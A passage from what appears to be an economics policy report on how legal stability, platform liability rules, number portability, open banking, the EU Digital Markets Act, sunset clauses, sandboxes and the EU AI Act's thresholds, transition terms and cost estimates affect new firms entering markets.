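The Cablevision ruling made the law both clearer and more favourable to cloud companies, so the study cannot show which change attracted the investment. The French ruling was clear but unfavourable. In November 2008 a Paris court ruled against Wizzgo, an online television recorder, and Wizzgo and similar services closed. Lerner and Rafert estimate that investment in French cloud companies then fell by $2.0 million a quarter relative to the rest of the EU. This evidence is weak, because recorded French investment was zero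 before the ruling and $0.45 million a quarter after it. But it fits the earlier example, in which a settled strict rule attracts no investment.

The clarity in America did not last either. Aereo, a New York company, designed an online television service to fit the 2008 ruling, but the Supreme Court held in June 2014 that the service infringed copyright. Aereo filed for bankruptcy that November.

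### Liability rules for online platforms

Two American laws gave online companies longer-lasting protection. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it had advertised its editorial control. Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, under which an online service does not count as the publisher of what its users post. In the 1997 case *Zeran v. America Online*, an appeals court held that Section 230 protected a service even if it left a post up after a complaint.

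Section 230 does not cover copyright. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 created a safe harbour for websites that host users' files, provided the websites meet conditions such as removing infringing material when a copyright owner notifies them. Bramble (2013) contrasts this "conditional immunity" with the "wholesale immunity" of Section 230.

Chander (2014), in *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, argues that these laws helped start-ups cross the "valley of death" between an idea and commercial success. Chander imagines a venture capital firm in 2005 deciding whether to invest $100 million in a photo- and video-sharing site that has millions of users but is losing money. If the site had to check every post or pay for its users' wrongs, damages and legal fees could consume the whole investment. The Stanford lawyer Daphne Keller similarly argues in Stanford CIS's *The strange story of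 Section 230* that the law made it possible to invest in companies that carried far too much speech to assess.

Chander contrasts the United States with Europe and Asia, where stricter rules on liability, copyright and privacy held back online start-ups. Google and Yahoo, for example, kept their search servers for Japan outside the country because they feared that Japanese copyright law made search engines illegal.

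This comparison between countries is weaker evidence than Lerner and Rafert's study, because the United States also had a huge home market and far more venture capital. Stricter liability did not stop South Korea's Naver and Kakao from becoming giants. Chander, whose research Google helped to fund, accepts that law was not the only cause of Silicon Valley's success, and compares the laws with those that helped nineteenth-century American industrialists, partly at other people's expense.

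### When the start-ups become giants

Facebook and YouTube were start-ups when these laws first helped them. Their owners are now among the largest companies in the world, but the laws have changed little. *Section 230* (2025), a legal history, calls the law essential to the internet's development but argues that it has not kept pace with the times.

Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a broader problem, "regulatory debt", which builds up when a government relies on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing new ones. They argue that America's failure to regulate the markets run by the largest technology companies led to new levels of concentration. If they are right, keeping old laws can entrench firms as much as passing new ones can. Teachout, by contrast, thinks existing law restrains AI companies better than a new agency would.

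Section 230 protects entrants on the same terms as incumbents. It lowers the cost of running a giant platform without raising the cost of starting a rival. It did not stop TikTok from reaching about 100 million American users within two years of its 2018 US launch, though TikTok also had a rich parent company.

The largest platforms get most of the benefit of Section 230 in dollars, but small ones need it more. If one post in 10 million leads to a lawsuit, and Section 230 saves the platform $1 million each time, a platform with 10 billion posts a year saves $1 billion, while a start-up with 10 million posts saves $1 million. If their annual sales are $100 billion and $2 million, the savings equal 1 per cent of sales for the large platform and 50 per cent for the start-up.

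The age of Section 230 may matter more for new kinds of product. The law protects a service from liability for content someone else created. The two members of Congress who wrote it have said it does not cover what an AI chatbot writes. A start-up that answers questions with AI-written text may therefore face lawsuits that a search engine avoids by listing other people's pages. Google runs the same risk with its own AI-written answers, but it could fall back on its list of links. This supports the fixity claim, because the law treated search companies alike until a product appeared that it did not seem to cover.

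### Would repeal help entrants?

A start-up can win in court and still be badly hurt by the legal costs. Veoh, a video site that competed with YouTube, relied on the copyright safe harbour when Universal Music sued it in 2007. It won in a district court in 2009, but the cost of the case helped to bankrupt it the next year. In 2007 Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion, but YouTube's owner, Google, could afford to fight until the case settled in 2014. Without the safe harbour, a company like Veoh would have had similar legal bills and a greater risk of paying damages.

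A court decision weakened Section 230 without any change in its text. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that the law can be a defence to liability but not an immunity from lawsuits, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. A platform can still ask a trial judge to dismiss a case early, but if the judge refuses, it generally has to litigate the whole case before it can appeal on this point.

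The decision let at least 2,400 lawsuits over social media addiction go ahead. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the court did not decide whether Section 230 covers their claims.

Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that Section 230 was valuable mainly because it got weak cases dismissed early. It quotes a 2008 opinion in which the Ninth Circuit warned against making websites face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Cope (2026) writes in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that the court's new ruling affects services "big and small". If defending a full case costs $2 million, a start-up with $3 million can afford one but not two. But the start-up may well be sued less often than Meta, because plaintiffs prefer defendants who can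 pay.

Full repeal would therefore probably hurt entrants that host user posts, but it could help firms that compete with platforms in other ways. For example, a magazine can be liable for the advertisements it prints, while Section 230 largely protects a website when a user posts the same advertisement there.

Changing Section 230 only for large platforms would keep its protection for start-ups, although they would lose it as they grew. The EU's 2019 copyright directive made a similar distinction. It made many platforms responsible for users' uploads unless they tried to license or block the material, but gave lighter duties to services less than three years old with annual sales below €10 million.

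Requiring every platform to screen posts would favour incumbents. YouTube's system for detecting copyrighted material has cost Google more than $100 million. In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg proposed that platforms should keep Section 230's protection only if they had systems for finding unlawful content, which Facebook already had. He suggested that the standard could vary with a platform's size, and whether the proposal created a barrier to entry would depend largely on this detail.

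### Stable text and predictable application

A firm plans around how officials and courts will apply a rule, and their approach can change even if the text stays the same. Officials can also make their decisions easier to predict by changing the written rules.

| | Application easy to predict | Application hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| **Written rules stay the same** | Section 230 in the years after *Zeran* | Copyright in remote recordings, 2006 to 2014 |
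| **Written rules change** | FDA guidelines for a kind of device | Export controls that officials impose and lift within weeks |

Stern's results support predictability more than fixed text, because firms gained when the FDA added to its written guidance. The Cablevision study also measured the effect of a new interpretation. Neither study compares an old rule with a revised one, so they don't show that entrants benefit when the text stays the same.

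The same distinction matters for regulators' promises. In *Commitment and Regulatory Independence in Practice*, Trillas and Montoya studied telecommunications regulators in 23 Latin American and Caribbean countries. They found that measuring only a regulator's legal independence could give a distorted picture of how well a country could commit to its rules. The combination of independence in law and in practice was associated with wider use of telephone networks.

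A rule with fixed wording helps new firms when it makes officials' decisions easier to predict, but a known timetable for revision can do much the same. If a firm spends 100 to develop a product that earns 40 a year, it recovers the cost in the third year, ignoring interest. With a rule that cannot change for five years, the firm can earn 200 before any revision. If officials can change the rule at any time, the firm has no such assurance, even if they leave it alone for a decade.

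## Rules meant to open markets and rules meant to be revised

A timetable for revision changes how long a rule lasts. Legislatures can also change what rules require, by imposing duties on incumbents that make it cheaper for new firms to enter the market. Incumbents still pay the cost of complying with these duties, but entrants benefit.

Many of these duties lower switching costs. Suppose a phone network charges €30 a month, and customers who leave lose a number that they would pay €60 to keep. If they expect to stay with their next network for a year, an entrant must charge less than €25 a month to win them. An entrant whose costs are €27 a month per customer stays out. If customers can take their numbers with them, and would pay only €12 to avoid the remaining trouble of switching, the same entrant can charge almost €29 a month and make a profit.

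### Keeping a telephone number

Letting customers keep their numbers when they switch networks could, in theory, raise or lower prices. A network can charge more when its customers are stuck, but it also competes harder for new customers because they will be stuck later. Most of the evidence points to lower prices. The US Federal Communications Commission made toll-free 800 numbers portable in May 1993, and the economist Brian Viard found in a 2007 study that AT&T then cut its prices for toll-free service.

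American mobile networks had to offer number portability from November 2003. Minjung Park (2011) found that within seven months average prices had fallen by 1 per cent for plans with the fewest minutes, 4.8 per cent for medium plans and 6.8 per cent for the largest. Daegon Cho, Pedro Ferreira and Rahul Telang (2016) estimated a fall of at least 7.9 per cent across 15 EU countries.

Incumbents can weaken a number portability rule by transferring numbers slowly. Sean Lyons (2006) compared countries and found that mobile portability lowered prices and increased switching where networks had to transfer a number within five days, but not where they could take longer. Portability can also help the largest network rather than an entrant. Mengze Shi, Jeongwen Chiang and Byong-Duk Rhee (2006) found that Hong Kong's mobile market became more concentrated after portability was introduced. They attribute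 this to cheaper calls within each network, which gave customers a reason to join the largest one once they could switch and keep their numbers.

The duty applies to the phone number, whatever radio technology carries the call, so it survived the move from GSM to later systems. But it doesn't help people who want to leave a messaging app and would lose their group chats.

### Open banking

Under open banking, a bank must share a customer's transaction records with another firm if the customer asks. Britain's competition authority decided in 2016 that the nine largest banks must do this and pay for the common technical standards. An EU directive introduced a similar duty from 2018.

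The records matter most in lending. Suppose 100 small firms each want to borrow €1,000 for a year, and ten of them will never repay. Their bank recognizes the ten from their accounts, turns them away and charges the others 8 per cent. A new lender without the records attracts all ten, plus perhaps 20 sound firms that shop around. It would have to charge 50 per cent to get its €30,000 back from the 20 that repay, and no sound firm would accept that rate. If it could use the records to identify and turn away nine of the ten bad risks, it would lend €21,000 and break even at 5 per cent, before other costs.

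*Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Buchak and Gornall, 2021) counted 49 countries whose governments had adopted open banking policies. Its 2022 version reported that venture investment in financial technology firms rose by 50 per cent after adoption, and by more where the policy was more comprehensive. Countries where consumers trusted such firms were more likely to adopt, so some of the investment might have happened without the policy. But high existing trust does not by itself explain why investment rose after adoption. Babina, Bahaj and colleagues later found in British data that consumers used open banking to get advice and credit, and that small firms used it to start borrowing from new lenders.

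In the model in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, borrowers who cost more to serve pay more once lenders can see their records. People who value their privacy also pay more, presumably because lenders take a refusal to share as a bad sign.

How well these rules open a market depends heavily on the terms of access. *Opening doors to open finance* (2026), a review of international experience, concludes that open finance needs standardized ways of sharing data to succeed. Without them, a start-up that spends €50,000 to connect to each bank would need €5 million to reach 100 banks. Fees can also make access expensive. In 2025 JPMorgan Chase demanded payment from the companies that fetch account data for American start-ups, and one of the largest, Plaid, agreed to pay.

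### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places duties of this kind on the largest online platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets two conditions for three years. It must have annual EU sales of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. It must also run a listed type of service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. By April 2026 the European Commission had designated seven companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) as gatekeepers for 23 services.

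Gatekeepers must, for example, let users remove pre-installed apps and move their data elsewhere, and WhatsApp must exchange messages with rival services that request it. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. A start-up has no duties under the DMA, so the incumbent carries the whole burden and *G*(*t*), in the notation of the burden claim, is negative.

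The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists some early benefits. More than 40 companies, most of them small or medium-sized, have used the new tools for moving data. New app stores have opened, and at least one new messaging provider has entered the market. But the Commission was judging a law it had proposed and enforces, after only two years, and the list contains no estimate of how many firms would have entered without the DMA. Independent work is less encouraging on at least one duty. Pape and Rossi (2026) studied the changes Google made to map results in its search engine and found little sign that rival map services gained visitors.

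Apple has also withheld some new features from European customers, such as controlling an iPhone from a Mac, and blames the DMA.

### Browser choice screens

The best-studied duty has required Apple and Google since March 2024 to ask EU phone users to choose a browser from a list, though each company decided which users would see the list.

Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, compared market shares in EU countries with those in other rich countries, using page views up to early 2025. The study used patterns common to all the countries to predict what each EU country's shares would have been without the DMA. On this estimate, the DMA lowered Chrome's share by 1.8 percentage points and Google Search's, which had been above 95 per cent, by about 0.6 points. Firefox and Opera gained the most among browsers, but less than half a point.

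Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, report an effect that sounds far larger, based on comparing daily use of Firefox in the 27 EU countries with use in 43 other countries. From 15 months after the duty began, use in the EU was 113 per cent higher on Apple's devices and 12 per cent higher on Android than it would otherwise have been. Apple showed the choice screen to existing users and later showed a stricter version to people who still had Safari as their default. Google showed it mainly on new phones, so far fewer people saw it.

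The two results are compatible because Firefox started small. It averaged about 4.8 million daily users on phones and tablets in the EU from 2022 to 2025. Its long-run rise across both operating systems was 26 per cent, or roughly a million users, in a population of about 450 million. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* reports that people chose Firefox six million times on the choice screens. Many of them must have already used Firefox or soon stopped using it every day.

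Akesson and colleagues, two of whom work for Mozilla, relied on Mozilla's own data. They could not see which browsers lost users or whether other browsers gained any. Chrome is one of the alternatives to Safari on an iPhone, so a choice screen can also move people from one gatekeeper's browser to another's.

Changing the default itself seems to do more. Turkey stopped Google from requiring or paying phone makers to install its search engine exclusively. Huawei then made Yandex the default on its phones, which helped shift about 10 per cent of the market to Yandex, according to research that Vasquez Duque cites. Yandex was already well known in Turkey, though, so an unknown start-up could not have expected the same result.

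### AI assistants and a list from 2022

The DMA entered into force on 1 November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its list of ten types of service includes virtual assistants, which then meant products such as Siri and Alexa, but has no entry for AI models or chatbots. By the spring of 2026 the Commission had not designated any virtual assistant.

The DMA required the European Commission to review the law by May 2026. Many respondents to the consultation wanted AI services added to the law's list of covered services, while gatekeepers and their allies mostly argued that the AI market was too young and competitive to need intervention. On 28 April the Commission concluded that the DMA was fit for purpose and needed no amendment, but promised to assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants. Kirkwood (2026), in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review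 Actually Changes*, describes the outcome as enforcement of the existing duties rather than a wider scope. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, urged the Commission to reconsider because digital markets, and AI especially, change so fast.

Developers of AI assistants nevertheless gained rights under the 2022 text, because Android was already listed as an operating system. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to let people wake a rival assistant by voice, as they can Google's own, and to let it carry out actions in other apps. Google must also share anonymized search data with competitors, Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*. According to Telecompaper's *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*, Google has until January 2027 to share the data and until July 2027 to open Android.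 Google, which has an obvious interest in resisting the order, warns of a security disaster, but the risk is real because thieves could target an assistant that can operate a banking app.

Cloud computing, by contrast, was on the list from the start, but the Commission did not designate any cloud services until 8 December 2026. It then designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which had led the market for nearly two decades, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. Neither met the numerical thresholds, which count end users. Because a data centre's end users are hard to identify, the Commission had to investigate each company's position separately. Listing a service therefore did not guarantee quick action, which weakens the case for blaming the list's age.

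The old categories fit less well when an AI service becomes the gateway. On 31 August 2026 the Commission brought ChatGPT under the strictest part of a different law, the Digital Services Act, by classing it as a very large search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think this confirms that the law can cover services that did not exist when legislators drafted it. But the classification rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and people also use ChatGPT for many other purposes.

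### Laws that expire

A review clause like the DMA's is one of several tools for making legislators or officials look at a rule again. These tools differ in what happens if nobody acts.

| Tool | If nobody acts | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | The legislature |
| Mandatory review | The rule stays | Usually the legislature, after a report |
| Power to update | The rule stays | The regulator, within limits |
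| Sandbox | The rule stays and the trial ends | The regulator, for the firms it admits |

A sunset clause requires a rule's defenders to win a majority to keep it, so they lose the advantage of inertia. No good general figure exists for how often legislatures simply renew expiring laws. The best-known evidence concerns American state agencies, which many states made subject to expiry after Colorado did so in 1976. According to a 1982 survey by the campaign group Common Cause, states had reviewed about 1,500 agencies, abolished nearly one in five, and kept fewer than half with little or no change.

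Occupational licences have proved much harder to remove. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons (2015) found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation, although many states regularly review their licensing boards. Temporary technology laws can also last. In 1998 Congress banned taxes on internet access for three years, then repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

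An expiry date can burden new entrants instead of incumbents. A 1976 law gave American cable companies a permanent right to retransmit broadcast television for a set copyright fee. In 1988, Congress gave satellite companies a similar but temporary right. It renewed the right to carry distant stations five times before making a narrower version permanent in 2019. Satellite firms, the newcomers, had to keep lobbying for something their main competitors held permanently.

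Temporary laws also bring back the uncertainty that makes firms put off investment. Congress extended the tax credit for research 16 times between 1981 and 2015, sometimes after it had already lapsed, so a company planning a five-year project could not count on it. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argued in 2006 that expiring tax provisions suit politicians because the beneficiaries must lobby and donate to campaigns again for each renewal. If that is right, sunset clauses favour firms that can afford to keep lobbying. But an incumbent still has to win a vote to keep an expiring rule, whereas it could keep a permanent rule by blocking a vote to change it.

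### Reviews and powers to update

Mandatory reviews avoid the risk of a sudden lapse, but they often change nothing. In 2007, the US Government Accountability Office compared federal agencies' reviews of their own regulations. Reviews required by law mostly led to no change, while those that agencies started themselves more often led to action. Agencies may treat required reviews as a formality. When they choose what to review, they may also pick rules they already want to change, which would produce the same pattern even if every review were thorough.

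One remedy is to combine a review with an expiry date. In January 2021 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless it reviewed them on time. The next administration withdrew the rule in 2022, before it took effect. Opponents had warned that the department lacked the staff to review thousands of regulations, and that useful ones would disappear by accident.

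Legislators can instead let officials update parts of the law, as several AI statutes do. The DMA lets the Commission update gatekeepers' existing duties within limits, but covering a new type of service requires a new law.

American copyright law shows how such a power can hurt customers who want to switch. The law bans breaking digital locks, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time. From 2006 an exemption let people unlock a phone to use it on another network. The Librarian then let it lapse for phones bought after January 2013, which made switching harder even though the statute had not changed. More than 100,000 people signed a petition, and Congress restored the exemption in 2014.

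Firms will disagree about how often officials should revise a rule. Suppose each revision costs a firm *K*, and the rule's growing misfit with technology costs it an extra *m* a year for every year since the last revision. If officials revise the rule every *T* years, the firm's average yearly cost is

*K*/*T* + *mT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*K*/*m*). For a start-up with a new kind of product, *K* might be €500,000 and *m* €250,000, so it would want a revision every two years. An incumbent whose product is the kind the drafters had in mind might have the same *K* but an *m* of only €40,000, and would prefer one every five years. A start-up with a conventional product would agree with the incumbent. Adaptive regulation therefore helps entrants with new technology more than entrants in general.

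### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms test a product on real customers under supervision and relaxed rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first one in 2016. The FCA can give a firm a restricted licence, waive some of its own rules or promise not to take action over a test that follows the agreed plan. Tests usually last about six months and involve a limited number of customers.

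Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, found that firms raised 15 per cent more capital after entering the British sandbox. Their probability of raising any capital increased by 50 per cent, and they were more likely to survive and to obtain patents. The FCA admitted firms in groups at different times, which lets researchers compare firms already inside with similar firms that entered later. This removes much of the bias from the FCA picking promising firms, but it cannot rule out that firms tend to apply just when they are about to raise money.

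Places in the FCA's regulatory sandbox are scarce. The FCA accepted 50 of the 146 applications to the first two groups, and 41 firms went on to run tests. Large banks can apply too, and HSBC and Lloyds were in the first group. Since 2021 firms have been able to apply at any time, but the FCA still needs staff to supervise each test.

If investors treat admission to a regulatory sandbox as a mark of approval, a rejected start-up may find it harder to raise money than if the sandbox did not exist. The firms inside could then gain partly at the expense of those outside. However, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found evidence of benefits beyond the participating firms.

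A regulatory sandbox relaxes the rules for a firm only during a test. Afterwards, the firm needs a full licence and must meet the ordinary requirements. If those requirements are out of date, the sandbox helps other entrants only when the regulator uses what it has learned to change them.

### Exemptions for small firms

A rule that exempts small firms gives them a reason not to grow. The best evidence comes from France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees. A firm of that size had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and follow a formal procedure for large redundancies.

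Suppose each extra worker adds €10,000 a year to profit, and reaching 50 employees costs a firm €60,000 a year. A firm with 49 employees loses money by hiring one more. It gains only if it grows to at least 56, and many firms cannot find enough new customers to grow that much.

French firms cluster just below the limit. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) used records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 to fit a model in which more talented managers run larger firms. They estimate that the rules are equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4 per cent of national income, compared with 1.3 per cent if French wages could fall freely to offset this cost. Workers lost the most, large firms lost somewhat less, and small firms gained.

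The spike at 49 employees may exaggerate the effect. Claire-Lise Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier (2010) found that the spike was much weaker in payroll records than in tax returns. Some firms may have under-reported their size instead of refusing to hire.

Firms near the limit also innovate less. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that the share of firms with patents dropped just below 50 employees, and that firms there responded less to new demand for their products. Their model implies that the rules reduced innovation in France by 5 to 6 per cent. The loss was in small improvements, not major inventions, because a firm that is going to cross the limit anyway has reason to try for a product that will take it far beyond 50 employees.

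Raising a limit moves the problem to larger firms. If the EU exempts companies with fewer than 750 employees from keeping data protection records, some might stop hiring at 749, though the cost of keeping records is probably too small to deter many. A 2019 French law instead delays many duties until a firm has stayed above the limit for five years in a row, so a growing firm has time to earn the money to pay for them.

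The DMA's size threshold probably discourages growth much less. A platform with 44 million users would gain a lot from another 10 million, and many of the duties would only stop it from doing things that hurt its rivals.

### Competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a more radical change. A government would set the outcomes it wants from AI systems, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer covered by the law would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would choose their own methods and compete for clients, while the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

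Private regulators could change their tests every month without waiting for the legislature, while the required outcome stayed the same. One of them might also specialize in small developers and offer a cheaper service than a single public agency would.

Developers would be tempted to pick the most lenient regulator. Suppose leniency brings a private regulator an extra €5 million a year in fees, and it would lose a licence worth €40 million if the government caught it. Leniency is profitable if the chance of being caught each year is one in ten, an expected loss of €4 million, but not if it is one in five, an expected loss of €8 million. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the danger of capture and rely on government oversight to prevent it. That oversight would be weakest for rare disasters, since a careless regulator might have a perfect record until the first one. Only a few companies build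 the most advanced models, so a private regulator could also lose much of its income by offending one client.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Europe's system for medical devices is even closer to the proposal. Manufacturers choose and pay a private certifier licensed by a national authority. One certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system of the French company PIP, which secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone until inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

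The EU responded with a stricter law that required every certifier to apply for a new licence. When the law took effect in May 2021, only about 20 certifiers had one, fewer than half as many as under the old rules. Manufacturers had to compete for the certifiers' time, and small companies in particular reported trouble finding a certifier that would take them on.

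## AI laws: thresholds, costs and transition periods

The European Union also uses private certifiers in its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. They assess AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. Most other developers with duties under the Act can assess themselves. American states have passed narrower laws aimed at companies that train the most powerful models.

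### Duties under the EU AI Act

The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose is on a list that includes screening job applicants, scoring credit and marking exams. Its developer must manage risks, check the training data, keep documents and logs, make human oversight possible, and ensure the system is accurate and secure. The developer must also have a quality management system, meaning written procedures and named people responsible for following them.

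General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have their own chapter in the AI Act. Laws measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (*General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*). Its developer must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes that developers of free open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

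They lose that exemption if they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to the European Commission. The developer has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Developers can contest the presumption, but must base their case on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

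Most start-ups build on somebody else's model, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that not every modification creates a new model that brings its own legal duties. The guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original, which few start-ups could afford.

The Act's threshold is adaptive. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend it when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its number of users. In the text of July 2026, the threshold was still 10²⁵, which the Commission describes as under review.

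### Who gains from the transition terms

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses, and a year later to AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of the old deadlines. A start-up deciding a year earlier whether to pay for compliance had to guess when the duties would apply.

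Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the matching requirements of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. Until the others appear, each company has to interpret the Act's broad wording for itself.

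The Omnibus made some substantive changes to the Act, such as banning AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent and weakening a duty to train staff in using AI. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, nevertheless calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only bought time. That seems fair for the core duties on high-risk systems, which will still apply in the end, but the new dates also determine which systems escape those duties.

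| Product | On the EU market before | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Generators of text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Must mark their output by 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |

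The transition period for general-purpose models comes from the original Act, as the online guide *Article 111* explains. A company that released a model in July 2025 had two years to comply, while one that released its first model that September had to comply immediately. This difference did little to protect the leading developers, because they replace their models within months and each new model also had to comply immediately.

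The exemption for high-risk systems is worth much more. Under the Omnibus, a single lawful sale before the deadline exempts every later unit of the same design. One firm might make its first EU sale of software for screening job applicants in November 2027, and another in January 2028. The earlier firm can keep selling its design to new private customers for years without meeting the high-risk duties, but the later one must meet them from the start. If the buyers are public authorities, the earlier firm must comply by August 2030.

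The exemption thus favours early products over late ones, whatever the size of the firm, and in the long run firms that do not exist yet lose the most. A start-up can qualify with one customer, and the delay gave it 16 more months to find one. A large American firm that enters Europe in 2028 gets no credit for its sales at home, because only the EU market counts.

Like the exemption for old power plants, this exemption also discourages improvement, because a major redesign triggers the full cost of compliance. Companies that frequently rebuild their software will soon lose the exemption, so it best protects incumbents that change slowly.

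### Reliefs for small firms

The Act is more lenient towards small firms than the GDPR is. For most breaches, the maximum fine on a large company is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is the lower of the two, so a start-up with sales of €2 million risks at most €60,000. The Omnibus extended the lower cap to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. But fines on developers of general-purpose models are set by a separate article with no lower cap for small firms, so a small model developer could in theory be fined €15 million.

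Small firms and small mid-caps can also file simplified technical documents. The Omnibus lets every small or medium-sized firm use a simpler quality management system, which the original Act allowed only for firms with fewer than ten employees. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that a firm using the simpler system must still meet all the Act's other requirements, and that a firm does not qualify if it has a "partner" or "linked" enterprise. That generally excludes a start-up if another company owns a quarter of it, although the EU's definition makes an exception for venture capital funds.

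Every member state must take part in a regulatory sandbox by 2 August 2027, only four months before the first high-risk duties apply. Tests in Britain's financial sandbox usually lasted about six months.

The size limits may change. Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament committees endorse proposals for simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026) reports that committees of the Parliament wanted a limit of 1,000 employees in a separate proposal.

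### Where the cost estimates come from

Discussion of the Act's costs centres on two figures, 17 per cent of an AI system's cost and €400,000. Both go back to a study that Andrea Renda and colleagues prepared for the Commission in 2021, before the Act's text was final.

They used the example of an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. Based on the work involved, they estimated that meeting five requirements (on data, documents, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy) would cost €29,277, or 17 per cent of the development cost. They estimated the cost of the quality management system separately.

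| Item | 2021 estimate | Relative to a €170,000 system |
|---|---|---|
| Five requirements | €29,277 | 17% |
| New quality management system | €193,000–330,000 | 114–194% |
| Upkeep of that system, per year | €71,400 | 42% |

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, then calculated that a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. This is roughly the highest set-up cost in the table plus a year's upkeep. The Center also predicted that such a firm's profit would fall by 40 per cent, which implies a profit of about €1 million before the law.

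In a 2021 reply, Moritz Laurer, Renda and Timothy Yeung objected that the 17 per cent was a maximum, for a high-risk system whose developer did none of the required work already. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to be high-risk. In its impact assessment, it allowed for what firms would do anyway and estimated the cost for a high-risk system at €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance, which together is 5 to 9 per cent of €170,000.

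Later papers repeated the figures without these conditions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the €400,000 to "some AI systems and models", but the 2021 study could not have covered the duties on general-purpose models because the proposal did not yet contain them. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) states that compliance could account for up to 17 per cent of a system's "total expense", although the study compared it only with development costs. It also gives €400,000 as the cost for some types of system, but most of that sum pays for procedures that a company can use for all its systems.

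*EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), a newspaper article, still put the burden at about €29,300 per system per year in October 2026. This is almost certainly the 2021 figure, rounded. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so nobody can measure their real cost.

### A small firm's budget

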